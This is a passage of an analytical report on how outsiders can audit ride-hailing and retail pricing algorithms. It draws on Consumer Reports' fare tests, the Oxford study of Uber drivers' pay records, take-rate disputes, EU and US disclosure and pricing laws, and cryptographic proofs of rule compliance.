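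Uber also blames GPS errors, which can make phones lying side by side appear up to 32 feet apart. This could matter if Uber still charged different prices on either side of a boundary, as it did in 2015. But volunteers in the remote tests seem to have typed in the addresses, so their phones' locations should have mattered less.

CBS News' *Traffic, distance and algorithms?* describes a test in which eight people in one room in Los Angeles opened the apps together, with their phones side by side, and looked up five rides. Their prices often differed by only a couple of cents, which Uber said confirmed that requests made at about the same time get about the same price. If such small differences are typical, GPS errors and slight delays do not explain gaps of several dollars. But a group of eight is far less likely than a group of 55 to include someone with an unusual price.

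### Could the test have raised the prices?

Both companies say dozens of people checking one route at once can look like a jump in demand. Patil says Lyft's algorithm is designed to respond to this. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers behind the 2015 audit, told Consumer Reports that a few dozen people were unlikely to have such a dramatic effect outside a busy surge area.

The audit's check supports Wilson only weakly, because it took place more than a decade ago and its simulated phones never requested the price of a trip. By 2017, according to Castillo, Uber's surge algorithm did take into account how many people had the app open.

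The Florida prices are better evidence. If the volunteers' requests had pushed up the fare, those who asked later should have seen higher prices, but more than 40 people saw almost the same price. That rules out a large effect for most volunteers on that route, but not on routes where prices varied more. Consumer Reports has posted its data and methodology online, and anyone with the screenshot times could check whether prices rose during each test.

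### Over 80% within 5%

Uber says that over 80% of the original fares in the data it received were within 5% of the median. That figure describes most riders' fares before discounts, so it is compatible with the median gap of 42.4% that Consumer Reports found between the highest and lowest prices after discounts. In Phoenix, all the base fares were within 5% of $57.50, but one person's final price was 38% higher than another's.

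Uber's figure is therefore reasonable evidence that its base fares were broadly consistent. But it does not cover Lyft, and up to a fifth of the fares could have been more than 5% from the median. A rider comparing apps also cares about the final price, which includes the discount.

### Discounts that lead back to the usual price

Almost half of the prices in the remote tests came with an apparent discount. Consumer Reports judged 12.4% of these discounts to be fictitious, up from 10.8% before the corrections. On the Florida route, a volunteer named Tessa saw $82.08 crossed out and replaced by $65.95. Dozens of others also saw $65.95, and at least one of them saw it with no discount.

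Uber says that Consumer Reports treated a discount as false if the final price was still above the median undiscounted fare for the route. In its example, a ride costs $12 because of conditions at that moment, and a $1 promotion lowers the fare to $11. If the median for the route is $10, the method counts this real discount as a fake one. Patil similarly says that Lyft's base price may have fallen by the time someone without a discount checks.

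These replies are unconvincing because, in several cases, the discounted prices were not scattered around the undiscounted ones. On a short route in Miami, most of the crossed-out prices were around $22.13, but 19 of the 24 people with a discount got a final price within a dollar of $14.95, the price one volunteer saw without any offer. Random market movements would rarely bring so many discounted fares back to the same figure. Keith Chen, an economist who helped create Uber's surge pricing, told Consumer Reports that its data show a baseline price.

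Uber explains offers like Tessa's differently. It says their banner, "Fares lower than usual", compares the fare with past prices and does not advertise a discount. That would explain why Tessa's price matched everyone else's. The dispute is then about whether a crossed-out price misleads riders, and a survey of riders could help settle that.

### Receipts from Portland

In Portland, Oregon, volunteers requested rides until the app matched them with a participating driver. Consumer Reports then compared the receipts and found that the platforms kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. On six trips driven by Mohamed Drissi, Uber kept $58.41 and Drissi received $66.73, excluding city and airport fees.

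Uber objects that the drivers were within a few feet of the riders, so they earned less than usual for the pickup and Uber kept more. This does raise Uber's share, but probably not by much. On a $20 fare, a 46% share gives Uber $9.20. If a normal pickup added $1 to the driver's pay, Uber's share would fall to 41%. To reach the 20% that Uber reports, the driver's pay would have to rise by $5.20 in total. Princeton's Workers' Algorithm Observatory analyzed data on other trips in Oregon and found that Uber kept 44% on average and Lyft 52%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether to subtract the cost of insurance, which Uber does and Consumer Reports does not.

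### Who had which data

Before publication, Consumer Reports gave Uber prices and discounts grouped by route, with names and some route details removed to protect the volunteers. Uber complained on 16 June that it had no request times, exact locations or driver receipts, and no way to match the prices with its own records. Consumer Reports could not see the supply of drivers, the predicted routes or the rules for offering discounts.

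Nine days later, Uber wrote that it had used the data to identify the volunteers and their quotes. Kravitz told The Capitol Forum that Uber had done so for all 174. Uber is therefore now much better placed to settle the argument about timing. It could publish the exact time of each request, without names, and show whether people who asked in the same second saw the same base price. Consumer Reports cannot do this from screenshots.

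### Why unequal prices do not reveal the objective

A press release from Consumer Reports (2026) describes the pricing algorithms as "designed to optimize revenue". That may be true, but price differences do not prove it. A bug made Uber's prices unequal in 2015. A company may also vary prices at random to learn how customers respond. A company that deliberately charges some customers more may be giving weight to something besides profit.

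Suppose a ride costs the platform $12 to provide. As the fare rises, requests from commuters and occasional riders fall at the same steady rate, reaching zero at $30 for commuters and $24 for occasional riders. The table shows the best fares under three policies. In the last policy, a dollar of benefit to riders counts as much as 50 cents of profit.

| Policy | Commuters pay | Occasional riders pay |
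|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit with one fare for everyone | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Maximise profit with separate fares | $21.00 | $18.00 |
| Give riders' benefit half the weight of profit, with separate fares | $18.00 | $16.00 |

The platform that charges everyone the same sets its fare only to maximize profit. The platform that gives weight to riders' interests charges commuters $2 more than occasional riders, but both groups pay less than they would under the single fare. To tell the two policies apart, an investigator would need to know what the ride cost to provide and how the number of requests changed with price, and volunteers who only look up fares can't supply either.

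Outside tests can do more to check what a company says about its inputs. Patil says that Lyft's base price does not depend on a phone's battery level, its operating system or the rider's saved addresses. Testers could change one of these at a time and see whether the price changes. Consumer Reports found that Lyft's patents describe a score for a customer's willingness to pay, but patents are weaker evidence than a test because a company may never use what it patents.

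Patil also says that riders who request the same trip at the same moment see the same upfront price. A test with simultaneous requests could disprove this.

### A better test

Such a test would start with software that makes every account request a fare within the same second, from identical map coordinates. The software would record the exact time of each request and reply, and save the base price, the discount and any banner separately.

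The researchers would also request the same quote several times from each account, to see how much the price varied for the same customer. If one account's quotes varied by 6% over two minutes, a 6% difference between two people who asked a minute apart would be weak evidence that the algorithm treated them differently. The researchers would have to leave enough time between requests for any held fare to expire.

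To find out whether the test itself raises prices, the researchers could use five accounts to request fares in some rounds and 50 in others, choosing the order at random. If the average base price were higher in the larger rounds, they would know how much of the variation they had caused.

The most important change would be to assign account histories at random. Existing customers differ in so many ways that researchers can't tell which difference affected a price. Researchers could instead open new accounts and, for a month, accept the full fare on a randomly chosen half. On the other half, they would close the app and wait for a discount. They would need to keep routes and phones similar across all the accounts during that month. Any consistent difference in later prices would then come from the history.

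If base fares normally vary between accounts by about 4%, the researchers would need about 63 accounts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% difference. Ten $15 rides per account would cost up to about $19,000 in total. Discounts vary more, so detecting effects on them would take more accounts. Uber could also ban software-controlled accounts, although it banned none in the 2015 audit. Volunteers could reduce that risk by using their own accounts and following a randomly assigned pattern for a month, but their earlier trips would make the results noisier.

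A difference between the groups would show that the company uses past behaviour to set prices or discounts. A difference only in discounts would support the companies' account of how they price rides. The researchers could repeat the test every year with new accounts to see whether past behaviour had come to matter more. If a state restricted personalised fares, as Maryland has done for prices in grocery stores, its regulators could use the test to check whether companies complied.

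## Changes after launch in drivers' pay records

Drivers' pay records cover years of trips, so they can show what an app charged before a rule changed. Volunteers who look up fares can test only what it charges today. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) studied records that 258 British drivers had obtained from Uber under data protection law. These covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, a period in which Uber changed how it splits each fare.

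Uber originally set UK fares by time and distance and kept a fixed commission, at first 20% and later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the country by that summer. Its software now sets the rider's fare and the driver's pay separately, based on location, time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed.

### Recovering the split from Uber's files

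Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the records on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. One listed trips, with a field called "original fare", and another listed payments. No trip number linked the two, so Binns and colleagues matched payments to trips using the recorded times. They could then compare the driver's pay with the fare. Individual drivers confirmed that the fare field held the price the customer had paid.

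This method did not work for one year of the data. In February 2022 the "original fare" stopped matching what customers paid, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments file. Uber was changing its payment arrangements at the time, after the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers were workers. The "original fare" regained its old meaning in February 2023, just as dynamic pricing began. An analyst who missed this could have thought the commission had changed when only the definition had. Because of the gap, no one can tell from these records whether the split changed with dynamic pricing or during the year before.

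### An hour's pay, with and without the waiting

The researchers could still calculate hourly pay for the missing year, because that does not require the fare. They used two definitions of working time. An employment tribunal had counted all the time a driver was logged in and ready to accept a trip, while Uber counts only time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. The figures below account for inflation but not drivers' costs, such as fuel.

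| Time counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time available for work | £22.20 an hour | £19.06 an hour | −14% |
| Only driving to pickups and carrying passengers | £37.01 an hour | £35.91 an hour | −3% |

The first row divided by the second is the share of time drivers were busy, which fell from 60% to 53%. About four-fifths of the drop in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits between trips, and the rest from lower pay while driving.

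Dynamic pricing may have lengthened drivers' waits, for instance if higher fares led to fewer requests. But several drivers who met the researchers blamed recruitment, and one spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. Uber doesn't pay drivers for the time they wait, so waiting drivers cost it very little, and they help riders get a car quickly. A company might recruit this way because it had put more weight on reliability and less on drivers' earnings, or because it only wanted to sell more trips.

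The averages also depend on who was driving. Among the 114 drivers with records for the whole two years, average hourly pay including waiting time fell from £18.52 to £17.07. It fell for 93 of them and rose for 21. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than the one across all drivers, but by their figures it is smaller, at 8% compared with 14%. Their description could still be correct if the figures for the 114 drivers are not adjusted for inflation.

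### How a stable average can hide a change

After the switch to dynamic pricing, Uber's cut still averaged 25% per trip. That supports the company's statement that its share had stayed stable. But an average of percentages counts a cheap trip as much as an expensive one. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30:

| Uber's cut of the £10 fare | Uber's cut of the £30 fare | Average cut | Uber keeps | Share of all the money |
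|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 25% | £10 | 25% |
| 10% | 40% | 25% | £13 | 32.5% |
| 40% | 10% | 25% | £7 | 17.5% |

The riders pay £40 in every case. If Uber moves from the first row to the second, it gains £3 and the driver loses £3, but the average cut per trip stays at 25%. Dividing the total Uber keeps by the total the riders pay would show the change.

In the Oxford data, Uber's median cut rose from 25% to 29%. The mean stayed lower because Uber kept very little on some trips and lost money on others, where it paid the driver more than the fare. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) reports the rise to 29% without identifying the figure as a median, so readers could easily conclude that Uber's average cut had gone up.

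Binns and colleagues also calculated how much Uber had left, after paying the driver but before its other costs, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This surplus rose 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Because the average cut had not changed, the researchers attribute the rise to larger cuts on more expensive trips, as in the second row of the table.

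Inflation and a change in Uber's commission could also account for much of the increase. The researchers say they adjusted hourly pay for inflation, but they don't say they did the same for the surplus, and UK consumer prices rose by about a fifth between the midpoints of the two periods. The earlier period also includes 2020, when, by their account, Uber's commission was still 20%.

The evidence on expensive trips also has a weakness, because the researchers grouped trips by the size of Uber's cut rather than by what riders paid. Where the cut was larger, riders paid more per minute and drivers earned less. Reuben Binns concluded in the University of Oxford press release that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute".

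That doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose riders pay either £1.00 or £1.40 a minute, drivers earn either 60p or 90p, and all four combinations are equally common. Uber's cut is largest when a high fare coincides with low pay, so grouping trips by the cut produces the same pattern. Yet drivers earn an average of 75p a minute whether the fare is high or low. In this example, Uber keeps 46% of the money from high fares and 25% from low ones. Someone would have to group the trips by fare to find out whether drivers earn less on expensive ones. Binns and colleagues have published code and data for their analysis.

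### Predicting pay with an older year's rule

The researchers also tried a version of the frozen-rule test. They fitted a model of drivers' pay to one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance, duration and time of day, then tested it on another year's. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse than that.

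| Year used to fit the model | Year predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |

The first three rows suggest that the old pay rule stopped applying in 2023 and that a new, equally regular one replaced it. Binns and colleagues conclude that drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which trips paid well.

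The last two rows make that conclusion much less certain. A model trained only on trips from 2019 predicted pay in 2024 almost as well as one trained on trips from 2023. A score of −54 also means the typical error was about seven times the normal spread in pay, and a moderate change in the pay rule could not produce an error that large. It is more likely that a variable changed its meaning or scale, as the fare field had.

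### American estimates that move in opposite directions

Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimates that Uber's take rate in the United States rose from about 32% in 2022, when upfront pricing was introduced, to 42% by the end of 2024. Upfront pricing separated fares from drivers' pay there, much as dynamic pricing did in the UK. The figures appear in Ocampo (2025), *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'*, a fact sheet from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for a legal cap on take rates.

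Sherman has since studied about 50,000 trips by three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa over nine years. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) reports that Uber's share of fares passed 50% in some cities in 2026. Fares and pay had begun to diverge in 2019, when Uber cut drivers' payouts, so upfront pricing was not the only cause. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, each driver had worked in one city for at least five years and mostly did standard or mid-priced trips. That makes the comparison over time more reliable, but three drivers are too few to represent drivers nationwide.

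A larger project, *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025), found that Uber's share, or take rate, fell over much of the same period. A Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, who linked their Uber accounts to a website that collected their past trips. Two of the researchers checked the data by taking rides together, one as driver and the other as passenger. Across 76,625 trips, Uber's take rate averaged 30%. It peaked at around 44% in 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024.

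Colorado may differ from the places Sherman studied, but FairFare's definition of the take rate could also explain the contrast. FairFare counts the fees that Uber charges the driver, which may not equal the whole gap between the fare and the driver's pay. Ocampo reproduces an Uber pay statement that attributes 17% of the riders' money to Uber and 45% to the driver. The other 38% covers taxes and "operational expenses". If Uber moved some of its costs from the fee into such a category, FairFare's take rate would fall even if drivers received no more.

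The FairFare data are also relevant to Uber's claim that surge pricing attracts drivers. Riders paid $5.93 more for a surge trip than for the average trip. Uber's fee was $2.94 higher, tips were 54 cents higher, and the driver's base pay was only 20 cents higher. The remaining $2.25 may include surge bonuses for drivers, which FairFare's calculation leaves out. Drivers could therefore have received anywhere from about an eighth to about half of the extra money.

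Drivers Union's *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) used annual tax summaries from 347 drivers, covering 1.4 million trips. The amount left after paying the driver rose from $4.69 per trip in 2019 to $13.06 in 2024, when it was 35% of fares. Because the summaries contain yearly totals, expensive trips count for more than cheap ones, so the average reflects any larger share taken from expensive trips. But the totals can't show which trips had the largest share taken or how much of the money went to insurance.

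### What counts as Uber's share

Uber's own figure of around 20% is lower than all of these estimates, partly because the two sides count different things. In an invented trip, the listed fare is $30 and a promotion lowers it to $27. The driver gets $14, insurance costs $5, and taxes and airport fees come to $2, leaving Uber $6.

| Definition | Calculation | Take rate |
|---|---|---|
| Listed fare minus driver's pay | $16 of $30 | 53% |
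| Rider's payment minus driver's pay | $13 of $27 | 48% |
| The same, minus taxes and airport fees | $11 of $27 | 41% |
| The same, minus insurance as well | $6 of $27 | 22% |

Binns and colleagues used the listed fare because a promotion is a discount Uber chooses to give. Uber subtracts promotions and outside fees in the weekly averages it has shown British drivers since around the end of 2024, so those averages can be lower than the Oxford figures for the same trips.

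Uber argues that insurance should not count as part of what it keeps, because states require the coverage and Uber pays that money out. Ocampo replies that drivers pay for their own fuel, repairs and insurance, and that Uber does not subtract those costs from the drivers' share. Both objections are reasonable. Insurance belongs in Uber's share for a rider who wants to know how much of a fare reaches the driver, but not for an investor who wants to know how much Uber can keep.

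Insurance accounts for only part of the gap between Sherman's figures and Uber's. Uber puts insurance at 15% of the average fare in Texas and 17% in Florida. Subtracting that from a 50% share leaves 33% to 35%, still above the 21% that Uber reported for the third quarter of 2025. Taxes, outside fees and promotions could account for some of the remaining gap, and the three drivers' trips may not have been typical.

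Insurance may explain more of the change over time. Uber says its American insurance costs per trip rose by more than 50% in the few years to early 2025. If fares had stayed the same, insurance that now takes 15% of the fare would have taken about 10% before. That would account for 5 of the 10 percentage points by which Sherman's first estimate rose. In California, where insurance takes 31%, the same calculation gives about 10 points, the entire increase.

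Insurance costs have started to fall, and how Uber uses the saving could show more about its priorities. Uber's *Q4 25 Prepared Remarks* told investors that lower insurance costs were supporting a healthier pricing environment in the United States. Gridwise's *Inside the Q2 2026 rideshare economy* reports that insurance costs per trip fell by more than 5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, Uber's average platform fee was $5.30, 14% higher than a year earlier, and its median price was 10.3% higher. Riders were choosing more premium trips, which probably raised both figures. If fares and pay for comparable trips had stayed the same while insurance became cheaper, Uber would have kept the saving.

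### Who volunteered, and what else changed

TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025) reports that an Uber spokesperson rejected the study, saying "We do not recognise the figures in this report." The company added that its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion in the first three months of 2025, up on the year before. That increase doesn't contradict a fall in hourly pay, because total earnings can rise when more people drive.

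Worker Info Exchange's estimate of drivers' losses is also weak. The group says UK drivers lost 1.6 billion in the year to March 2025 (TaxiPoint gives the figure in dollars), based on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20% to 30%. But the British records show that Uber took an average cut of 25% both before and after dynamic pricing. Richardson (2026) reports in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* that the group's international arm has since filed a collective action in Amsterdam, claiming that UK drivers lose an average of £5,300 a year.

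The 258 drivers were volunteers from a workforce of about 100,000. Uber sent the records between October 2023 and December 2024, after the pay system had changed, and drivers whose pay had dropped had more reason to ask for them. The sample could therefore exaggerate the fall in pay. But volunteers' records don't always support their complaints. The drivers who answered FairFare's survey guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares, when it actually took 33%.

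Binns and colleagues also had no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The staggered introduction might have provided one, because for a few months in 2023 London drivers had the new system while some drivers elsewhere still had the old one. Researchers could compare how pay changed in the two groups, but they would need the exact launch date for each city, which Uber has not announced, and most of the drivers in the sample worked in London.

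### The same aim without a fixed commission

The old commission constrained the program by fixing the driver's share at 75% of the fare. Removing such a constraint can change fares and pay considerably, even if the program still maximises the same thing.

Suppose riders request 30 trips an hour minus the fare in pounds, and the program sets the fare to maximise what Uber keeps after paying drivers. With a 25% commission, that fare is £15. Riders take 15 trips an hour, drivers earn £11.25 for each, and Uber keeps £56.25. Now suppose Uber can set pay separately and enough drivers will accept £9 a trip. The fare rises to £19.50, riders take 10.5 trips an hour on average, and Uber keeps £110.25. Riders pay more and drivers earn less, although the program's objective, which gives no weight to either group, is the same in both cases.

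Ending the fixed commission therefore changed how Uber's pricing weighs drivers' interests, because their pay no longer rises automatically with fares. Uber's cut in the records now ranges from below zero to more than half the fare, which confirms that the commission is no longer fixed. Researchers can't tell from the records whether Uber also changed how much weight its program gives to drivers or riders. To find out, they would need to know how many riders turned down each fare and how many drivers turned down each offer of pay.

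Taking a different share of each fare could make rides more reliable. Under a fixed commission, a short trip with a long drive to the pickup may pay too little for any driver to want it. If Uber takes 10% of that fare and 40% of a more expensive one, the expensive trip helps to pay for the cheap one, and more riders get a car. Drivers should then accept short trips more often than they did before 2023, and the reliability argument is much weaker if they don't.

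In early 2024 Khosrowshahi told investors that Uber was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". The program could do that by paying more for trips that drivers tend to refuse, or by finding the drivers who will accept the least. Uber's records of its offers for each trip, including those that drivers declined, would help distinguish the two. If the program offered the same trip to several similarly placed drivers and consistently offered less to those who had accepted low pay before, it would be using their past behaviour to hold down their pay.

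## Disclosure duties, court orders and proofs of the rule in use

Outsiders can sometimes use the law to get records that a company would not volunteer. A driver in the European Union can demand an explanation of an automated decision, and a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. These powers mostly exist to protect privacy, workers or competition, so they only occasionally reveal how a program weighs its aims.

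### A driver's right to an explanation

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this right to ride-hailing, ordering Uber to explain how it used drivers' personal data to allocate trips and set fares and pay. The court also ordered Ola, a rival company, to explain how it used fraud probability scores and profiles of drivers' earnings.

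In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice set out what such an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the system used, and how far different data would have changed the result. A company can't comply just by sending a complex formula.

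An explanation of this kind works like a small set of test cases. A driver might learn that an offer would have been £1 higher if they had turned down more trips the month before, which their own pay records can't show. But the driver might not learn how the program weighs Uber's revenue against drivers' earnings, because that weight is not the driver's personal data and may be the same for everyone.

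The right helps shoppers and thermostat owners even less. A markdown on a sandwich involves no personal data, and a court is unlikely to find that a one-degree change in a living room has a significant effect. Drivers also need more than an explanation. In a law journal article, Mike (2026) concludes that explanations are necessary but not enough without human oversight and a right to challenge the decision.

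### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell the people who work through them the main parameters their automated systems use and the "relative importance" of each. The duty covers systems that affect earnings, including the pay for each job, and it protects self-employed drivers as well as employees.

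Platforms must provide this information before they make a change that affects working conditions. Workers' representatives get a detailed version. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must also pay the reasonable costs of an expert to help the representatives examine a substantial change.

The directive does not define "parameter". If the word means an input, such as distance, a platform could comply without disclosing anything about its aims. Suppose it pays drivers 80p per kilometre and 20p per minute. A 10-kilometre trip that takes 20 minutes pays £12, two-thirds of it for distance. If the platform cuts both rates by a tenth, it would have to give notice of the change, and the driver would get £10.80, but the relative importance of distance and time would stay the same. Drivers could argue that the platform's own margin is also a main parameter, since the program uses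 it to set pay. Courts will have to decide whether they are right.

Two less prominent rules may help researchers more. Drivers can have a platform send their data directly to someone else, so a project like FairFare would depend less on its own tools for collecting trip data. On request, platforms must also give authorities and drivers' representatives the average income and weekly hours of their regular drivers. Researchers who obtained those averages could check whether drivers who volunteer their records are typical.

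Most EU countries missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three that had passed the necessary laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight others, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, put the final count at four. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which the keywords of Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, list with the other three.

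The European Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Until a country does, its drivers generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although they can still use the GDPR.

Breaking existing law can be expensive for platforms. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to fire drivers. They also describe a 2020 ruling in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system reduced couriers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. The court could condemn that rule without working out what Deliveroo's software maximised.

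### Personalised prices and end-of-day discounts

In 2026, Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey became the first American states to restrict the use of personal data to set individual prices, according to News From The States. Maryland's law took effect on 1 October and bars large food shops and food delivery services from using personal data to charge someone more for most groceries. Connecticut's law starts on 1 July 2027 and covers retailers of all kinds (Leser, 2026, *2026 Acts Affecting Business and Jobs*).

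The Maryland and Connecticut laws don't mention perishable food. Ordinary markdowns remain legal in both states because every customer in the shop sees the same price. Connecticut also explicitly allows prices to change over time with supply and demand.

Maryland nearly banned same-day markdowns by accident. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) still shows an earlier definition of dynamic pricing, since replaced, that covered changing a price within the same business day because of demand or other factors. Read literally, that definition would have stopped a shop from cutting the price of bread in the evening. The industry objected, and one of its examples was end-of-day discounts on perishables (Modern Retail, 2026). The final law allows those discounts, but it also lets shops charge everyone more at busy times.

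Shops could use discounts to get around a ban on price rises during the day. A shop that wants to charge $2 for bread in the morning and $3 at noon could set the regular price at $3, offer a morning discount, and end the discount at noon. To separate these disguised price rises from ordinary discounts, a law could allow unlimited discounts only on items close to their expiry date.

Ride-hailing companies sell a service, so they probably fall under a different part of Connecticut's law. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Various Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Proposals* (2026) lets businesses other than retailers and delivery services use personal data to raise a price online if they display a notice such as "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Uber and Lyft deny using personal data to set base fares, so they would presumably show no notice. If an outside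 test with randomly assigned account histories then found higher base fares for some accounts, the state would have evidence of a violation.

The law does not require notice of personalised discounts, but it defines a discount as a price below one that the seller has regularly advertised for a substantial period. A trip with an individual fare may never have had such an advertised price, so a company could find it hard to prove that a promotion qualifies.

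The Connecticut General Assembly loosened the rules for retailers before they took effect. *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) would have required retailers to offer certain discounts to everyone who met the published terms. Its replacement drops that requirement and adds exemptions for discounts that attract new customers or encourage people to buy another product. Consumer Reports wants the state to tighten the exemptions and let consumers sue.

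For now, only the attorney general can enforce the law in Connecticut, and Maryland doesn't let consumers sue either. Maryland must also give a company 45 days to fix a violation before taking action. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026), the attorney general's office asked for one lawyer and one technologist to enforce the law, at a cost of about $325,000 a year. Both states restrict one input to a pricing program without requiring the company to disclose what the program maximises.

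Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has asked companies directly about surveillance pricing. The committee Democrats' *Pallone Continues Inquiry into Surveillance Pricing Practices* (2026) announced letters to ride-hailing, ticketing, travel and food delivery companies on 22 October, with answers due by 5 November. Pallone had already written to 25 large corporations in May and eight airlines in July. As a member of the minority party, he can't issue a subpoena, so the companies may refuse or answer selectively. The announcement also describes investigations that found different fares for rides ordered "at the same time", but Uber disputes that the rides in the Consumer Reports test were ordered simultaneously.

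### Advertising a cut in waste

From 27 September 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 requires supermarkets to have better evidence if they advertise their markdowns as good for the environment. It bans vague claims such as "eco-friendly" unless the company can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. It also bans claims about a whole business that are true of only one part.

The rules are stricter for promises about the future. The company must publish a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets and dates, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly. If a chain advertised that new bread discounts would prevent 2 million kilograms of waste a year, and presented this as an environmental benefit, it would probably need such a plan.

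Authorities can ask a company for its evidence for a claim about the past, such as a 5% cut in waste. They could find out what the 5% was compared with, which Tesco has not said about its British stores. Those stores are outside the EU, although Tesco also operates in several EU countries. But the claim could be true even if the program gave no weight to waste. A chain's objective would become part of the claim only if the chain advertised something like "we put waste before profit".

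### Grab's frozen algorithm and Amazon's Project Nessie

In September 2018, Singapore's competition authority ordered Grab to keep the pricing algorithm and driver commission rates it had used before buying its rival Uber's Southeast Asian business that March. The authority found that the deal had substantially reduced competition, and it fined the two companies about S$13 million in total.

The authority had found that fares, net of promotions, rose by 10% to 15% after the merger. Freezing an algorithm does not necessarily prevent such a rise. If the company halves a S$2 promotion on a S$10 trip, the rider pays S$9 instead of S$8, an increase of 12.5%, although the algorithm still produces a fare of S$10. The same algorithm will also charge more if the merger leaves fewer drivers on the road. An order to protect riders therefore has to cover promotions or limit the final price.

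The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in September 2023, partly over a pricing program called Project Nessie, whose purpose is in dispute. The FTC alleges that Nessie identified products for which other online shops would match a price rise, raised Amazon's price, and kept it high once the others had followed. It also alleges that Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit, and that Amazon turned the program off during busy shopping periods, when the company expected more scrutiny, and back on afterwards.

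Amazon says the FTC has mischaracterised the program. The company says Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, did not work as intended, and was abandoned several years before the lawsuit. In 2024 the judge let the claim proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true, and the court scheduled a trial for February 2027.

Amazon's records could help distinguish between the two accounts. If Nessie was meant to prevent unsustainable prices, it should have raised prices mainly on products selling at or near a loss. If the FTC is right, it should also have raised them on products that were already profitable, most often where rivals were likely to follow. Economists could also compare the same products just before and just after Amazon turned the program on or off, using dates that outsiders watching its prices would not have known.

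### Proving that a price followed the rule

A company could let outsiders check that it follows a fixed rule without showing them the rule. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a version of this in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). For a markdown engine, it could work as follows.

1. The company puts the complete rule in a file, including the weights, constraints and forecasting model. It adds a long random number and uses a standard formula to calculate a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash. It publishes the fingerprint with a version number and a start date.
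2. Each time the program sets a price, the company also publishes a fingerprint of the inputs, such as the stock and the time of day.
3. The company's software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This is a piece of data that convinces anyone who checks it that the rule behind the first fingerprint, applied to the inputs behind the second, gives the price on the shelf. It reveals nothing else about the rule or the inputs.
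4. A customer's phone or a regulator's computer checks the proof.

The company can't alter the rule afterwards, because even a tiny change to the file would produce a different fingerprint. Without the random number, a rival who knew everything except the weight could work it out by calculating the fingerprint for 1p, 2p, 3p and so on until one matched.

The company could also prove selected facts about the rule, such as that the weight on waste is at least 20p, or that a new version changes only the forecasting model. This would be a useful check on reweighting if the company had to prove the fact for every version. The fingerprint alone would show only that something in the file had changed.

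Zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing than the calculation they check, which could be a problem for a large forecasting model. Tesco's fresh food system would be easier to check, because staff look up the discount in a table of answers that Tesco has calculated in advance. If the table has about a million answers, the company can combine their fingerprints in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint represents the whole table after 20 rounds. To prove that a discount came from the table, it supplies only that entry and 20 other fingerprints, which total 640 bytes if each is 32 bytes long. This proof takes less computing, but it reveals the entry it checks and does not show how Tesco calculated the discount.

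### False inputs and bad rules

A valid proof does not guarantee that the inputs were honest. In the 20-pack shop, a program with a weight of 20p and an honest forecast charges £1.40. If the company enters a forecast that is two sales too high at every price, the program charges £1.50, the price it would charge if it ignored waste. The proof would be valid in both cases because the program applied the same rule.

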